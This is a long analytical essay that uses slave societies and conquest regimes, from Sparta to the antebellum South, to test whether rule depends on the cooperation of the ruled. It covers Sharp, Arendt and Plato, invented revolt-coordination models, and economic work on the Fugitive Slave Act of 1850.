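# Slave societies and conquest regimes as tests of whether rule needs the cooperation of the ruled

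## The claim that rule needs the cooperation of the ruled, and how to test it

In most recorded societies, a few people have governed a much larger number, who often gained little from it. Political writers have long found this odd, because the many would seem to have the advantage in any fight, yet they pay the taxes, do the work and sometimes die in wars the few started. Simone Weil, in *Meditation on Obedience and Liberty*, an essay written in the late 1930s with Stalin's Russia in mind, compared this to scales on which the gramme outweighs the kilogramme. She doubted that fear of death could explain it, since people went on obeying even where obedience was as dangerous as revolt.

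On one view, rulers get their power from other people. A ruler is only one person, and the soldiers, clerks, food, money and news of plots that government needs must come from people who could stop supplying them. Rulers therefore depend on the cooperation of those they rule, and if enough people withdrew it for long enough, the regime would fall without a battle. The main sources of this claim are *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, which La Boétie wrote as a French law student in the mid-sixteenth century; Hume's 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*; and *How Nonviolent Struggle Works* (2013) by Gene Sharp, an American theorist of nonviolent action, which is a short version of his 1973 book.

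Slave societies and conquest regimes are the hardest cases for the claim because in both, a small group often subjugated a much larger one that had little reason to think the arrangement rightful. A slave society is one in which slavery is central to production and to the position of the ruling group. Eighteenth-century Jamaica, whose economy depended on sugar estates, fits this definition, while Massachusetts in the same period does not, although some households there owned slaves. A conquest regime is rule by a group that took power by force from outside and stays distinct from the people it governs, as the British did in India.

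La Boétie made an exception for conquest. When a nation has to serve because it lost a war, as Athens did under the Thirty Tyrants, he thought its obedience was sad but not puzzling. But the exception covered only the first generation, which submits to force. Later generations, he argued, serve willingly because they have known nothing else. Sharp allowed no exception, writing that "all government is based upon consent".

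### Cooperation, consent and acquiescence

Whether rule needs the consent of the ruled depends on what counts as consent. Sharp divides it into free consent, which people give because they see merit in the ruler, and "intimidated consent", which they give because they fear punishment. He counts the second as consent because a threat works only if the person threatened decides to give in. A prisoner obeys if he walks to jail, but not if the guards drag him there. If men refuse to dig a ditch, shooting them doesn't get it dug. Atack (2016), in *Transformative Nonviolence, Power and Social Change*, concludes that even people who face death for disobeying can still choose whether to accept that punishment.

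The claim contains a sound observation, which is that nearly everything a master wants from a slave depends on the slave deciding to do it. Guards can move, confine or kill a slave, but they cannot make the slave hoe a field by those means.

If obeying at gunpoint counts as cooperation, the claim that rulers need cooperation is circular. Ruling people includes having them obey, so the claim means only that rulers must have obedience in order to have obedience. Nothing that could happen on a plantation, for example, would count against it. If two hundred people hate the owner but work for fear of the whip, they have given intimidated consent. If they rise and burn the house, they have withdrawn their consent. If the militia then rides in and kills them, the claim still holds because the militia consented to serve the owner.

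The appeal to the militia has a precedent in the debate over Sharp's work. Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, a sympathetic review essay, calls the doctrine "the consent theory of power" and takes consent to include passive acquiescence as well as active support. An earlier critic, Koen Koch, had objected that states concentrate so much power in their own institutions that losing popular support would barely affect them. Martin replied that Koch had misread the theory, because Sharp counts police and soldiers among the people whose consent a ruler needs. That is a fair reading of Sharp, but it shifts the question from the cooperation of the ruled to that of the enforcers, and a master's dependence on the militia gives no power to a slave who has no influence over it.

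Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* that giving way to force is an act of necessity, not of will, or at most an act of prudence. This matches ordinary usage, since few people would say that a man consented to a robbery because he handed over his purse.

- Cooperation is something the ruled do that the regime needs and that they could withhold at a cost to themselves, whether or not they approve of the regime.
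- Consent is willing acceptance of a regime as rightful. People can cooperate without it.
- Acquiescence is not resisting, for whatever reason, including fear.

A woman who cuts cane while an overseer watches is cooperating, but we can't tell from her work whether she consents. A man too old to work who stays on the estate and makes no trouble is acquiescing, but he supplies nothing the estate needs. Someone who reports a plot to the master is also cooperating, whether out of loyalty, for a reward or under threat.

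This definition still counts forced work as cooperation, but two conditions keep the claim from becoming empty again. The regime has to need the particular thing, and the ruled have to be able to withhold it. Either condition can fail. A planter who can buy a replacement from the next ship hardly needs the labour of any one slave. Martin makes a similar point about free workers: they could in principle leave a factory and set up on their own, but police would clear them off any property they occupied and the owner would hire others.

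The ability to withhold cooperation is also a matter of degree. Some people will risk a flogging, but fewer will risk death, and hardly anyone will risk death without some assurance that others will act at the same time. Sharp writes that withdrawing consent matters in proportion to how many people disobey and how much the rulers depend on them. Historians can at least try to estimate both.

### Three versions that evidence could refute

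With the words separated, the claim breaks into three, and each could turn out to be false.

- The consent version: rule needs the willing support of the ruled.
- The services version: rule needs things that the ruled do and could withhold, such as work, information and military service.
- The enforcers version: rule needs cooperation only among the rulers and their enforcers, meaning the people who watch, catch and punish on the rulers' behalf.

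Rousseau gave the consent version its best-known form when he wrote that the strongest man is never strong enough to remain master unless he turns strength into right and obedience into duty. Sharp sometimes holds it too, despite the doctrine of intimidated consent. He writes that obedience will scarcely become habitual unless it is loyal, and that rulers need "more than reluctant outward compliance". If Rousseau and Sharp are right, a slave society in which most of the enslaved think their bondage wrong should be short-lived or always near collapse, and masters should work hard to persuade slaves that they owe obedience. La Boétie's remark about custom also suggests that people born into slavery should resist less than people whom traders have recently seized. A slave society that lasted for generations while its slaves took every good chance to leave would refute the consent version.

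In the services version, rulers need the services of the ruled but not their approval. This implies that masters should make concessions wherever they cannot easily watch or replace the people they depend on. These concessions would include garden plots, customary limits on the day's task, rewards for informers, and perhaps freedom for those who fight. A general refusal to serve should do the rulers serious harm. Evidence that masters could use violence to get all they needed, easily and indefinitely, or could get it from other people, would count against this version.

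In *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (1993), a feminist critique with the same title as Martin's essay, McGuinness reports two counterexamples from the political scientists Lewis Lipsitz and Herbert Kritzer. A ruler who wants land or minerals can kill or drive off the few people living there. An occupier can hold a country without its inhabitants' help by bringing in enough people to outnumber them. The first example hardly describes a slave society, because the masters want labour. Even without historical evidence, it is therefore close to certain that masters needed slaves' work, but whether this need gave slaves any power over their masters is an open question. A regime may not even need the ruled for information or military service, since it might find spies and soldiers among its own people.

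A ruler who needs people's work to make a profit also does not necessarily need it to stay in control. If every slave on an estate stops work, the planter faces ruin at the end of the season, but the militia can be there the same week. Over a longer period, control also depends on the slaves' work, because income from the crop pays for the militia's weapons.

The enforcers version of the claim has respected sources, including some of the same writers. In a later part of the *Discourse*, La Boétie describes a tyrant who rests on five or six favourites. Six hundred people profit under these favourites, and six thousand under the six hundred, until much of the country is tied to the tyrant in this way. Hume allowed that a sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his subjects "like brute beasts", but thought that he must have led his mamluks or praetorian guards "like men, by their opinion".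 Plato had already made a related point about the safety of slave owners, and Hannah Arendt returned to it in the twentieth century. Enforcers also don't have to approve of the ruler. Guards who all dislike him may each keep obeying because none of them knows what the others think.

If the enforcers version is right, the slaves' hatred of their rulers should make little difference to how long a slave society lasts. The society should be stable while its free people and troops stay united, and in danger when they quarrel or a foreign army arrives. Its rulers should spend more effort on disciplining one another, for instance by compelling white men to ride patrol, than on winning over the slaves. A case in which a united, well-armed ruling group lost control because its slaves stopped cooperating would be strong evidence against this version.

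McGuinness notes that even the invaders in Lipsitz and Kritzer's examples need the cooperation of their own subjects, but argues that this does not save Sharp's claim, because if those subjects desert the invader, the occupied population has still not withdrawn any cooperation. The distinction is harder to draw where the enforcers come from the ruled population. Most of the soldiers who held India for Britain were Indian, so British dependence on them is evidence for the services version as much as the enforcers version.

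### The cases

Six regimes give the three versions something to fail against. The ratios are rough.

| Place | Kind of regime | Dates | Ruled to rulers |
|---|---|---|---|
| American South | Slave society | Late 1600s to 1865 | 1 slave to 2 white people (1860) |
| Jamaica | Slave society | 1655 to 1838, under Britain | 10 slaves to 1 white person (late 1700s) |
| Saint-Domingue (now Haiti) | Slave society | 1697 to 1793, under France | 12 to 15 slaves to 1 white person (1789) |
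| Sparta | Slave society and conquest regime | About 700 to 370 BC | 7 helots to 1 Spartan soldier (479 BC) |
| British India | Conquest regime | 1757 to 1947 | 2,000 Indians to 1 European (early 1900s) |
| South Africa under apartheid | Conquest regime | 1948 to 1994 | 4 other people to 1 white person (1960) |

The helots were a subject population who farmed the land for Spartan citizens. Many descended from the people of Messenia, whom Sparta had conquered. Ancient writers disagreed about whether to call the helots slaves or something between slave and free. Apartheid was not slavery. Most white South Africans of the period were born in the country, but they owed their position to colonial conquest, and the law kept them apart from everyone else.

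A ratio also depends on who counts as a ruler. White people outnumbered slaves in the American South, which makes it similar to Lipsitz and Kritzer's second counterexample. But most white people owned no slaves, and the enslaved outnumbered the owners by about ten to one, so the owners' safety may have depended on what their poorer neighbours were willing to do. In India, where the ratio was 2,000 to 1, Europeans almost certainly did not rule unaided. Hume thought that force is always on the side of the governed. The governed were more numerous in five of the six cases, but a headcount leaves out the better weapons and the freedom to meet and travel that the rulers usually had.

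### Biases in the record

Masters and their officials wrote most of what survives about slavery. Some people who escaped from slavery in the American South published accounts of it, but the helots left no writing. The owners' accounts distort the record in two directions. Owners described contented slaves when they defended slavery in print, but in a panic they recorded vast conspiracies, often based on confessions obtained with the whip.

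A reliable report of what someone did may still leave the motive unclear. Plutarch says that the Thebans ordered some captured helots to sing the songs of Spartan poets, and that the helots refused, saying their masters would not like it. They may have refused out of a kind of consent that Spartan contempt had drilled into them, or out of caution, because they expected to go home to those masters.

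The other bias is towards regimes that survived, since those that fell quickly left few records. We may therefore be missing excellent evidence for the services version, such as a conquest that collapsed within five years because nobody would grow its food or guide its patrols. The well-documented cases lean towards rulers who had found some way of getting what they needed. Each regime's records are also selective. A plot betrayed by an informer produced a trial and a transcript, while a plot that its members quietly dropped produced nothing, so informers may look more decisive than they were. Slow work that no overseer noticed also went unrecorded.

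Some evidence suffers less from these faults. A law that fined planters for going to church unarmed is much stronger evidence than a planter's opinion of his slaves' loyalty, because a legislature had no reason to impose that burden on its own voters unless it thought the danger was real. Comparisons also help, especially between regimes that looked much alike but ended differently, such as Jamaica and Saint-Domingue.

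## Why masters need one another: the argument from Plato to Arendt

Plato made an early case that masters depend on one another more than on their slaves. In Book IX of the *Republic*, Socrates asks why rich men who own many slaves are not afraid of them. Glaucon answers that the whole city stands ready to help each citizen. Socrates then imagines a god moving a man, his wife and children, his property and his fifty or more slaves to a wilderness where no free person can help him. The man would be terrified that the slaves would kill him and his family. He would have to flatter some of them, make them promises and free them against his will. He would be even worse off, Socrates adds, if he were surrounded by neighbours who did not allow anyone to own another person and who punished any master they caught.

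Plato was writing about tyrants, whose lives he thought resembled this man's, and was not criticising slavery. But his thought experiment works like a controlled comparison. The owner has the same slaves and weapons in both places, and only the presence of other free people differs. If he is safe among them in the city and in danger without them, they were protecting him. Without them, he also starts to make concessions to his slaves, as the services version predicts for a master who cannot easily use force.

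Plato's case is imagined, so it isn't evidence of what happened to real masters, but other Greek writers thought the danger was real. Xenophon, a contemporary of Plato, wrote in his dialogue *Hiero* that citizens act as one another's bodyguards against slaves and criminals, and that many masters had been killed by their slaves. Vujčić (2023), in *Large Scale Slave Revolts in Ancient Greece*, cites Plato and Xenophon against older historians who supposed that Greek slaves rarely revolted because their owners treated them well.

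Hume's despot is in much the same position as Plato's slave owner. He can drive his subjects like animals, but he must lead his guards by their opinion. In *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary*, Hume argued that fear cannot be the original source of a tyrant's power, because one man's "bodily force can reach but a small way". The rest of his power comes from what people think of him, or from what they presume others think. Hume also thought that governments rest partly on a belief in the right to property. In a slave society, that belief would give a poor man who owned no slaves a reason to help catch his neighbour's runaway slaves.

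This explains why a ruler needs helpers, but not why the helpers can defeat a larger group whose members could also help one another. Gaetano Mosca, an Italian political theorist, thought the answer was organization. As James Burnham paraphrases him in *The Machiavellians* (1943), a small organized group always has more power than a large disorganized one. Mosca's example was that a hundred men who act together will defeat a thousand who do not, because they can deal with the thousand one at a time.

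Simone Weil went further and argued that large numbers are a weakness. In *Meditation on Obedience and Liberty*, she wrote that the few form a whole because they are few, while the many are only "one plus one plus one". Twenty men would probably kill one man in a street fight, but in colonial Vietnam one or two foremen could flog twenty labourers in turn at a sign from a white man. She thought organizing the masses could not reverse this, since only a limited number of people can hold together. Moments of unanimity, such as the French strikes of June 1936, ended when people had to return to their daily work.

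Weil was probably wrong about the limit. About eight million white people lived in the American South in 1860, far too many to know one another, yet they combined effectively through militias and courts. Their advantage came more from having such institutions, which they did not let slaves form, than from being few.

Hannah Arendt, the German-American political theorist, applied the argument to slavery. She defined power as people's ability to act together, and violence as the use of instruments such as weapons. In *On Violence* (1970), she argued that even slavery, the most despotic form of rule she knew of, rested on "the organized solidarity of the masters" rather than on superior means of coercion as such. Weapons give a government an advantage only while soldiers and police obey orders to use them. She noted that in the Hungarian revolution of 1956, the arms changed hands within hours.

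### The argument in four steps

Together, these writers support an argument that none of them set out in full:

1. No master can hold a large number of slaves alone.
2. The slaves on an estate can overpower the free people who live there.
3. Their risings usually fail because free people from elsewhere combine faster than slaves do.
4. A minority of masters therefore cannot keep ruling without elite cohesion, which is the readiness of the ruling group's members to act together against the ruled despite their own quarrels.

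Greek history offers a small test of this argument. Leaving aside the helots, Vujčić finds only three reasonably certain slave revolts in the ancient Greek world. In about 135 BC, after hearing of a successful revolt in Sicily, more than a thousand slaves rose in Attica, the region around Athens, and others rose on the island of Delos. The authorities crushed both risings quickly, and on Delos the citizens had expected trouble. About thirty years later, slaves in the Attic silver mines killed their guards, seized the fortress at Sunium and raided the countryside for a long time before they were defeated.

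The miners could overpower the people directly in charge of them, as the argument requires, and free people from elsewhere eventually defeated them. Three revolts are little evidence, though. Arendt (1969), in *Reflections on Violence*, an earlier version of her essay, called the rarity of slave rebellions notorious. McKeown (2011), in *Resistance among chattel slaves in the classical Greek world*, warns that the record slave owners left may not reflect how important resistance was. Vujčić replies that a large revolt could hardly have escaped notice, because it would have needed a city with many slaves, and those are the cities we know best. But small risings that ended within a day could easily have gone unrecorded.

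### A worked example

Suppose that 200 enslaved people and 5 free people live on an estate. The free people of the district can muster 300 armed men, each of whom is a match for 3 rebels. The household alone can hold off only 15 rebels, so the 200 can take the estate in a night. But the muster can hold off 900, so a successful rising needs at least five such estates at once. If quarrels among the free cut the muster to 100 men, it can hold off only 300 rebels, and two estates are enough.

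| Free men who fight | Rebels each can match | Rebels needed | Estates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (one household) | 3 | More than 15 | 1 |
| 300 | 3 | More than 900 | 5 |
| 100 | 3 | More than 300 | 2 |
| 300 | 1 | More than 300 | 2 |
| 100 | 9 | More than 900 | 5 |

These numbers are invented, and they assume that everyone on an estate fights. If half the people are too young, old or ill to fight, the rebels need ten estates against the full muster and four against the reduced one.

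The estates also have to rise together. If all five rise on the same night, the muster faces 1,000 rebels and can match only 900. If they rise on five successive nights, it faces 200 at a time and wins every fight, as in Mosca's illustration.

The size of the estates matters too. The historian Eugene Genovese, whose conditions for slave revolt Vujčić reviews, thought revolts were more likely where estates held 100 or 200 slaves, as in the sugar colonies, than where they held about 20, as in the American South. With 20 slaves on each estate, 46 estates would have to rise together against the full muster. If quarrels cut the muster to 100 men, 16 estates would still have to rise together.

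### Why joining first is dangerous

Everyone on the five estates might gladly fight in a rising of a thousand people and still be right not to start one. Whoever moves first takes the risk before knowing whether anyone will follow. If fewer than 900 others join, the muster will probably kill those who do. If the rising succeeds, people who waited may be freed too. Each person is therefore safer waiting, and no rising happens if everyone waits.

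Suppose a woman on one estate would risk an even chance of death for an even chance of freedom, and everyone else on her estate is ready to fight. She thinks each of four neighbouring estates has an 80 per cent chance of rising on the agreed night, independently of the others. Against the full muster she needs all four to rise, and the chance of that is about 41 per cent (0.8⁴), so she stays at home. Against a muster of 100 she needs only one, and the chance that at least one rises is over 99 per cent.

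The slaves on the other estates can make the same calculation. If they also see a 41 per cent chance of success, they will stay at home, so her estimate of 80 per cent was too high. Whether the slaves expect a revolt to fail or succeed, their expectation can therefore help make it true. A quarrel among the free helps the rebels by reducing the number they need and, if they hear about it, by making each of them more willing to join.

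This may be why news from Sicily mattered in Attica and on Delos. It reached many slaves at about the same time and gave each a reason to think others might act, even though it did not weaken the local citizens. Without such news, the woman would have to ask people on the other estates what they meant to do, and any of them might report her. Weil thought the first rule of policy for masters was to make those below them feel powerless. Public punishment would have that effect here, because it makes each slave less confident that others will join.

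Free people also have to coordinate, since every militiaman would rather someone else rode out. But 300 militiamen who can match 900 rebels expect to beat 200 rebels, so the first to arrive takes much less risk. Militiamen can also meet openly, travel by road and follow officers they have already chosen, and a court can fine those who stay at home.

### Whether better weapons would be enough

A household with good enough weapons would not need its neighbours. In the worked example, each of the 5 free people would have to be a match for 40 rebels. Swords and muskets fell far short of that, especially as the 5 had to sleep and slaves worked in the house where the guns were kept. So the claim that no master can hold many slaves alone was almost certainly true of past slave societies, but it depends on technology. Arendt accepted that robot soldiers could change that.

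She was wrong, I think, to play down the masters' weapons, however.

In the example, two estates are enough whether the free men lose their advantage in arms or their number falls from 300 to 100. Masters with better weapons can also withstand more quarrels, since 100 men who can each match 9 rebels are as strong as 300 who can each match 3.

Weapons and cohesion are still not interchangeable. An advantage in arms usually changes over years, while a quarrel can break up a militia in a week and set its members shooting at one another. The advantage also depends partly on organization. In *On the Ruling Class*, Mosca (1939) argued that courage in battle comes mostly from training and surroundings. Egyptian peasants, whom their rulers had long thought too meek to fight, became good soldiers when Egypt's ruler, Mehemet Ali, put them into Turkish and Albanian regiments. If Mosca was right, a militia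 that stops drilling together will lose some of its three-to-one advantage, and slaves who gain military experience will reduce it further.

### Divisions among the enslaved

Perhaps masters were safe because their slaves could not unite. The historian Geoffrey de Ste. Croix thought the obvious reason Greek slaves seldom revolted was that they came from many peoples and spoke many languages, so they could hardly organize a revolt.

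Divisions of this kind did not always prevent slaves from organizing. Vlassopoulos (2011), in *Greek Slavery*, describes an inscription from the Attic mining district in which eleven men, almost certainly slaves, dedicated an offering to Mên, a god from Anatolia. Their names suggest different origins, but they had formed a club with a common fund. A religious club is much safer to join than a plot, so the inscription proves only that such men could organize for some purposes. However, miners in the same district revolted twice in the second century BC.

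The helots, who shared a language and lived in their own communities, alarmed their masters more. In a treaty of 421 BC, Athens promised to help Sparta with all its might if the slave population rose, and Vlassopoulos points out that Sparta made no such promise to Athens. Cartledge (2024), in *Sparta*, takes the treaty as evidence that the Spartans saw the helots as a single population that could revolt together, unlike the separately acquired slaves of other cities. The Spartans were united themselves and still wanted outside help, so how united masters need to be seems to depend on how united their slaves are.

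The same is true in the worked example. If the woman gives each neighbouring estate a 95 per cent chance of rising, the chance that all four will rise is about 81 per cent, and she joins even against the full muster. If she gives each only a 50 per cent chance, the chance that all four will rise falls to about 6 per cent. But if a quarrel among the masters then cuts the muster to 100 men, she again needs only one of the four. Her chance of getting it is about 94 per cent, so divided slaves can become dangerous when their masters are divided too.

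Even if slaves on different estates could never revolt together, the free would need 67 men to defeat the 200 people on a single estate. That is about thirteen times as many as live in the owner's household. Divisions among slaves mean that a master needs less help from other free people, but he still needs some.

### Why cohesion may not be enough

Slaves often gained when free people fought one another. During a civil war on the Greek island of Corcyra in 427 BC, both sides offered freedom to the slaves in the countryside, and most joined the democrats. More than 20,000 slaves fled Athens after 413 BC, during its war with Sparta. Vujčić notes that the slaves did not mount a revolt of their own in either case, but both cases support the view that quarrels among masters weaken their hold on slaves. The Haitian Revolution also began while the colony's free people were fighting one another.

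Unity among masters did not always prevent revolt, though. Genovese listed a split ruling class among the conditions that make revolts more likely, but Vujčić finds that no such split played a part in the revolts in Attica and on Delos. This barely weakens the argument, because both revolts failed and the argument is more about whether revolts succeed than whether they begin.

A story from the island of Chios is harder to reconcile with this argument. According to a Greek writer of perhaps the third century BC, runaway slaves led by Drimacus held a mountain refuge and beat every force the citizens sent against them. The citizens eventually let him take agreed amounts of food and goods. In return, he stopped the raids and sent back runaways who had no real grievance. Historians disagree about how much of this happened, and some treat it as fiction. Vujčić rejects the romantic details but accepts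 that large numbers of slaves fled, held a mountain stronghold and fought for some years. If he is right, the free citizens could not recover their slaves from the mountains, even though there was no known split among them.

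## Slavery as a relation enforced by third parties

On Chios, an owner could do little to recover a runaway who had reached the mountains, because Drimacus decided who went back. In the city, neighbours would have returned the same person at once. Whether someone is a slave therefore depends partly on how other people treat him. Third-party enforcement means that people who are neither master nor slave, such as judges, neighbours, jailers and border officials, enforce a master's power.

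*Slavery and Social Death* (Patterson 1982), a comparative study of slavery around the world, defines slavery as "the permanent, violent domination of natally alienated and generally dishonored persons". A natally alienated person has lost every recognised claim of birth. Slaves had parents, partners and children, but nobody else had to respect those ties. A dishonoured person has no standing of his own, only his master's. A master can whip a slave without help, but he needs courts and neighbours to treat the slave's marriage as void.

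Patterson's comparison with debt bondage shows how much this mattered. In many societies, a creditor controlled his debt-servants as completely as his slaves and could sell them, and they usually served for life. But their children almost never inherited the bondage, while slaves' children did because no third party had a recognised claim to those children.

Lewis (2016), in *Orlando Patterson, property, and ancient slavery*, defends the older definition of a slave as someone's property, and argues that Patterson attacked a notion of property that lawyers do not use. Slavery depends on third parties under the property definition too, because owning something in law means having rights that other people must respect.

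### A master's power in court

*State v. Mann*, an 1829 decision of the Supreme Court of North Carolina, is a famous statement of how far a master's power went. John Mann had hired Lydia, a slave of Elizabeth Jones, for a year. When he tried to punish her for a small offence, she ran, and when she would not stop, he shot and wounded her. A jury convicted him, but the court reversed the verdict. Judge Thomas Ruffin wrote that "the power of the master must be absolute" if the slave's submission was to be perfect, and that a slave had to understand that "there is no appeal from his master".

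Ruffin rejected the claim that rule needs the consent of the ruled. He thought no moral argument could persuade even the most stupid person that he had a duty to work for someone else's benefit, so obedience could come only from "uncontrolled authority over the body". Patterson thinks Ruffin underrated moral influence but was right about force, since masters in every known slaveholding society thought they needed the whip.

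Other people set limits on the power that Ruffin called absolute. The state could prosecute a stranger who beat Lydia, Jones could claim damages from Mann if the wound lowered Lydia's value, and the legislature could restrict owners by statute. Ten years later, in *State v. Hoover*, Ruffin held that a master must not kill his slave. He also took the community's habits as the best evidence of how much power masters needed. The court gave Mann an owner's power even though, according to NC ANCHOR, a North Carolina history site, he was a poor man whom owners would not have thought worthy of it.

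Mann fired the gun himself, and the court helped him by letting him go unpunished, which took no effort. Masters also needed more demanding help from society, such as men to ride patrol, catch runaways and hold them in jail.

### Borders where third parties refused

Borders provide a real version of Plato's thought experiment, because the master and the slave stay the same while the third parties change.

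Charles Stewart brought James Somerset from North America to England in 1769. Somerset left him two years later, and Stewart's men seized him and put him on a ship bound for Jamaica to be sold. In 1772 Lord Mansfield, the chief justice, ordered his release. House Divided's *Somerset v. Stewart* reproduces a text in which Mansfield called slavery so odious that "nothing can be suffered to support it, but positive law", meaning law that people have expressly made. But the *Gentleman's Magazine* printed a version without that passage, according to Colonial Williamsburg's *What Is Your Verdict*. Lincoln's Inn, one of London's societies of barristers, says that in 1785 Mansfield himself said the case had settled only that a master could not force a slave to leave the kingdom.

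Even on this narrow reading, Stewart lost a powerful means of control. The threat of sale to a sugar estate could make a servant in London obey, but only while English judges allowed masters to carry it out.

From 1693 Spain offered freedom to slaves who fled from the English colonies to Florida and became Catholics, and it enlisted some of the men in its militia. Owners in South Carolina could hardly send a patrol after them without risking a war. Spain withdrew the offer in 1790 under American pressure.

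Mexico abolished slavery in stages between 1829 and 1837, and repeatedly refused to sign a treaty for the return of American runaways. *The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850* (Hummel and Weingast 2006) reproduces 1850 census figures of 29 permanent escapes among about 58,000 slaves in Texas. The rate was slightly higher than Kentucky's, although Kentucky bordered free states and Texas did not. The census did not record where the 29 went, but Mexico is the most likely destination for many of them.

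The northern United States provides the best test, because the law there let owners use their own force while the states withdrew their help. Most northern states had passed personal liberty laws, which punished the kidnapping of free Black people or gave alleged fugitives protections such as a jury trial. Pennsylvania convicted Edward Prigg, a Maryland slave catcher, of kidnapping. In *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842), the US Supreme Court ruled that an owner could peacefully seize a runaway in any state, but that state officials did not have to help him. Seven northern legislatures then forbade their officials to take part in recaptures or closed their jails to fugitives.

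This ruling did not satisfy the owners, which suggests that private force was not enough. Charles Faulkner, a Virginia politician, complained in 1847 that slaves were leaving "in gangs of tens and twenties" and that owners gave up hope of recovering them once they had crossed into Pennsylvania. He probably exaggerated the numbers, but southerners soon demanded that the federal government supply the help that the states had withdrawn.

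### Why a thousand escapes a year mattered

In the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, Congress enlisted third parties to help slaveholders recapture people who had escaped. Federal commissioners decided claims without a jury and without hearing the accused person's testimony. They earned $10 for granting a claim and $5 for rejecting one. Officers could order bystanders to help, and anyone who obstructed them faced up to six months in prison and a fine of up to $1,000.

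The census counted 1,011 permanent escapes in 1850 among 3.2 million slaves, or about 0.03 per cent. Many historians have therefore thought the Fugitive Slave Act was mainly symbolic. James McPherson wrote that southerners wanted it "less for practical advantage than as a matter of principle", because northern help for runaways insulted their honour.

Hummel and Weingast reply that the average is misleading because most permanent runaways were young men, the most expensive slaves, and because the escape rate was far higher near free states. A man who earns his owner $120 a year is worth $1,200 at 10 per cent interest. If he has a chance p each year of escaping for good, his value falls to $1,200 × (1 − p) × 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + p). The table applies their formula to four states.

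| State, 1850 | Recorded escapes | Slaves | Estimated yearly rate for young men | Value of a $1,200 man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | 26 | 2,290 | 5.7% | $720 |
| Maryland | 279 | 90,368 | 1.5% | $1,020 |
| Virginia | 83 | 472,528 | 0.09% | $1,190 |
| South Carolina | 16 | 384,984 | 0.02% | $1,200 |

The escape rates for young men are rough estimates, which Hummel and Weingast get by multiplying each state's overall rate by five. That would be correct if, for example, young men were 15 per cent of slaves and 75 per cent of fugitives. They also note that young men usually sold for about 10 per cent less in Richmond, Virginia, than in Charleston, South Carolina. But Virginia's recorded escapes explain a gap of only about 1 per cent, so either the census missed most escapes or something else lowered Richmond prices. The argument is much stronger for Maryland and Delaware.

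Owners in the deep South lost few slaves to escape, but they needed the border states' votes in Congress. Border owners were selling slaves south, both because of the risk of escape and because the cotton land there was better. As they did so, their states had less reason to defend slavery. Between 1830 and 1860, slaves fell from 23 to 13 per cent of Maryland's population and from 18 to 10 per cent of Missouri's. A Maryland senator proposed that the Treasury pay owners for runaways they could not recover. Senators from further south objected, one of them arguing that this would free the border states' slaves at public expense. They wanted the runaways returned, which suggests that they cared about more than honour or compensation.

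Hummel and Weingast also think the Act tested whether northern support was credible. By admitting California, Congress gave the free states a majority in the Senate. Southerners had to trust northern Democrats to admit more slave states later, but these Democrats had recently voted to keep slavery out of land taken from Mexico. Southerners held 38 per cent of the House, so they needed the votes of about a fifth to a quarter of northern members to pass a bill. If enough northern members voted for a law their voters hated, they might do so again.

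This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker. Free-state Democrats voted 27 to 16 for the Act, while 39 northern representatives and 15 northern senators stayed away. The vote showed that many northerners would let such a law pass, not that they would support it. Hummel and Weingast's best quotation about testing opinion is a senator's wish "to feel the pulse of the Senate", but he was talking about a different proposal.

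### Whether the Act worked

Recorded escapes fell to 803 in 1860, although the slave population had grown by more than a fifth. The historian Stanley Campbell traced 332 people whom owners or officials had seized in the decade after the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, and about 90 per cent of them were returned to slavery. Lennon (2016), in *Slave Escape, Prices, and the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850*, estimates that the Act raised slave prices in the northern slave states by up to 35 per cent relative to those further south. Owners also advertised for fewer runaways and offered smaller rewards.

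*After 1850* (Pinsker 2018) considers the Fugitive Slave Act a spectacular failure in practice. Pinsker finds only about 125 commissioners' hearings in Campbell's data, while committees that helped runaways in New York, Boston and Philadelphia recorded more than 1,250 successful escapes. He concludes that runaways who reached a free state were at least ten times more likely to succeed than to fail. Juries rarely punished those who helped them, and one man's punishment in Indiana was an hour in the courtroom.

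The government also struggled to find willing enforcers. The historian Wingert studied 81 arrests under the Act up to the end of 1854 and finds that temporary deputies took part in about three-quarters of them. Neighbours could make the work unpleasant. In Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, Commissioner Richard McAllister sent back more fugitives than any other commissioner, but his church forced him off its vestry, and voters rejected his deputies when they stood for constable. He resigned within two years.

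Campbell's 90 per cent is the share of captured people who were sent back, while Pinsker's estimate covers everyone who crossed the border, so both could be right. Neither includes people who did not try to escape because the Act made it look harder. Prices are better evidence of this deterrent effect, since buyers were risking their own money. But by Hummel and Weingast's formula, a 35 per cent rise would mean the Act had removed a yearly risk of about 3 per cent, twice their estimate for young men in Maryland. The Act probably reassured border owners, though perhaps less than Lennon's highest figure implies.

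The political effects of the Fugitive Slave Act were much worse for slave owners. Cobb (2015), in *One of American History's Worst Laws Was Passed 165 Years Ago*, accepts that border owners faced a real risk, but argues that the Act did little to protect slavery and helped bring it down. It angered northerners who had cared little about slavery until federal officers began seizing people in their towns. This is consistent with Hummel and Weingast's account of motive, since owners could have had sound reasons for wanting the law and still misjudged the reaction.

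### Rewards, pursuit and public policing

Owners could also discourage escape by treating slaves better or by chasing those who ran. Lawrimore (2023), in *Repression of enslaved Americans’ protest*, models this as a game between an owner and an enslaved worker. The worker is either skilled or unskilled, and the owner can judge only by her output. He pays a reward for high output. She chooses how much to produce and later whether to run, and if she runs, he decides whether to chase her. Chasing her is worthwhile only if

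(chance that she is skilled) × (fall in her chance of escape) × (her output − her reward) > cost of pursuit.

The owner chases runaways who have shown their skill and may not pursue those who seemed to be poor workers. A skilled woman who plans to escape therefore has a reason to work badly first.

Suppose skilled work is worth $100 to the owner, pursuing a runaway costs $8, and one worker in five is skilled. A skilled woman could earn $60 in freedom, and the punishment for a failed escape is as bad for her as losing $10. With these invented numbers, Lawrimore's formulas give her these expected payoffs if the owner chases only proven good workers.

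| Reward | Chance of escape (not chased / chased) | Stay | Hide her skill, then run | Work well, then run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 50% / 25% | $10 | $27.50 | $16.25 |
| $15 | 50% / 25% | $30 | $32.50 | $33.75 |
| $35 | 50% / 25% | $70 | $42.50 | $68.75 |
| $5 | 20% / 10% | $10 | $8 | $6.50 |

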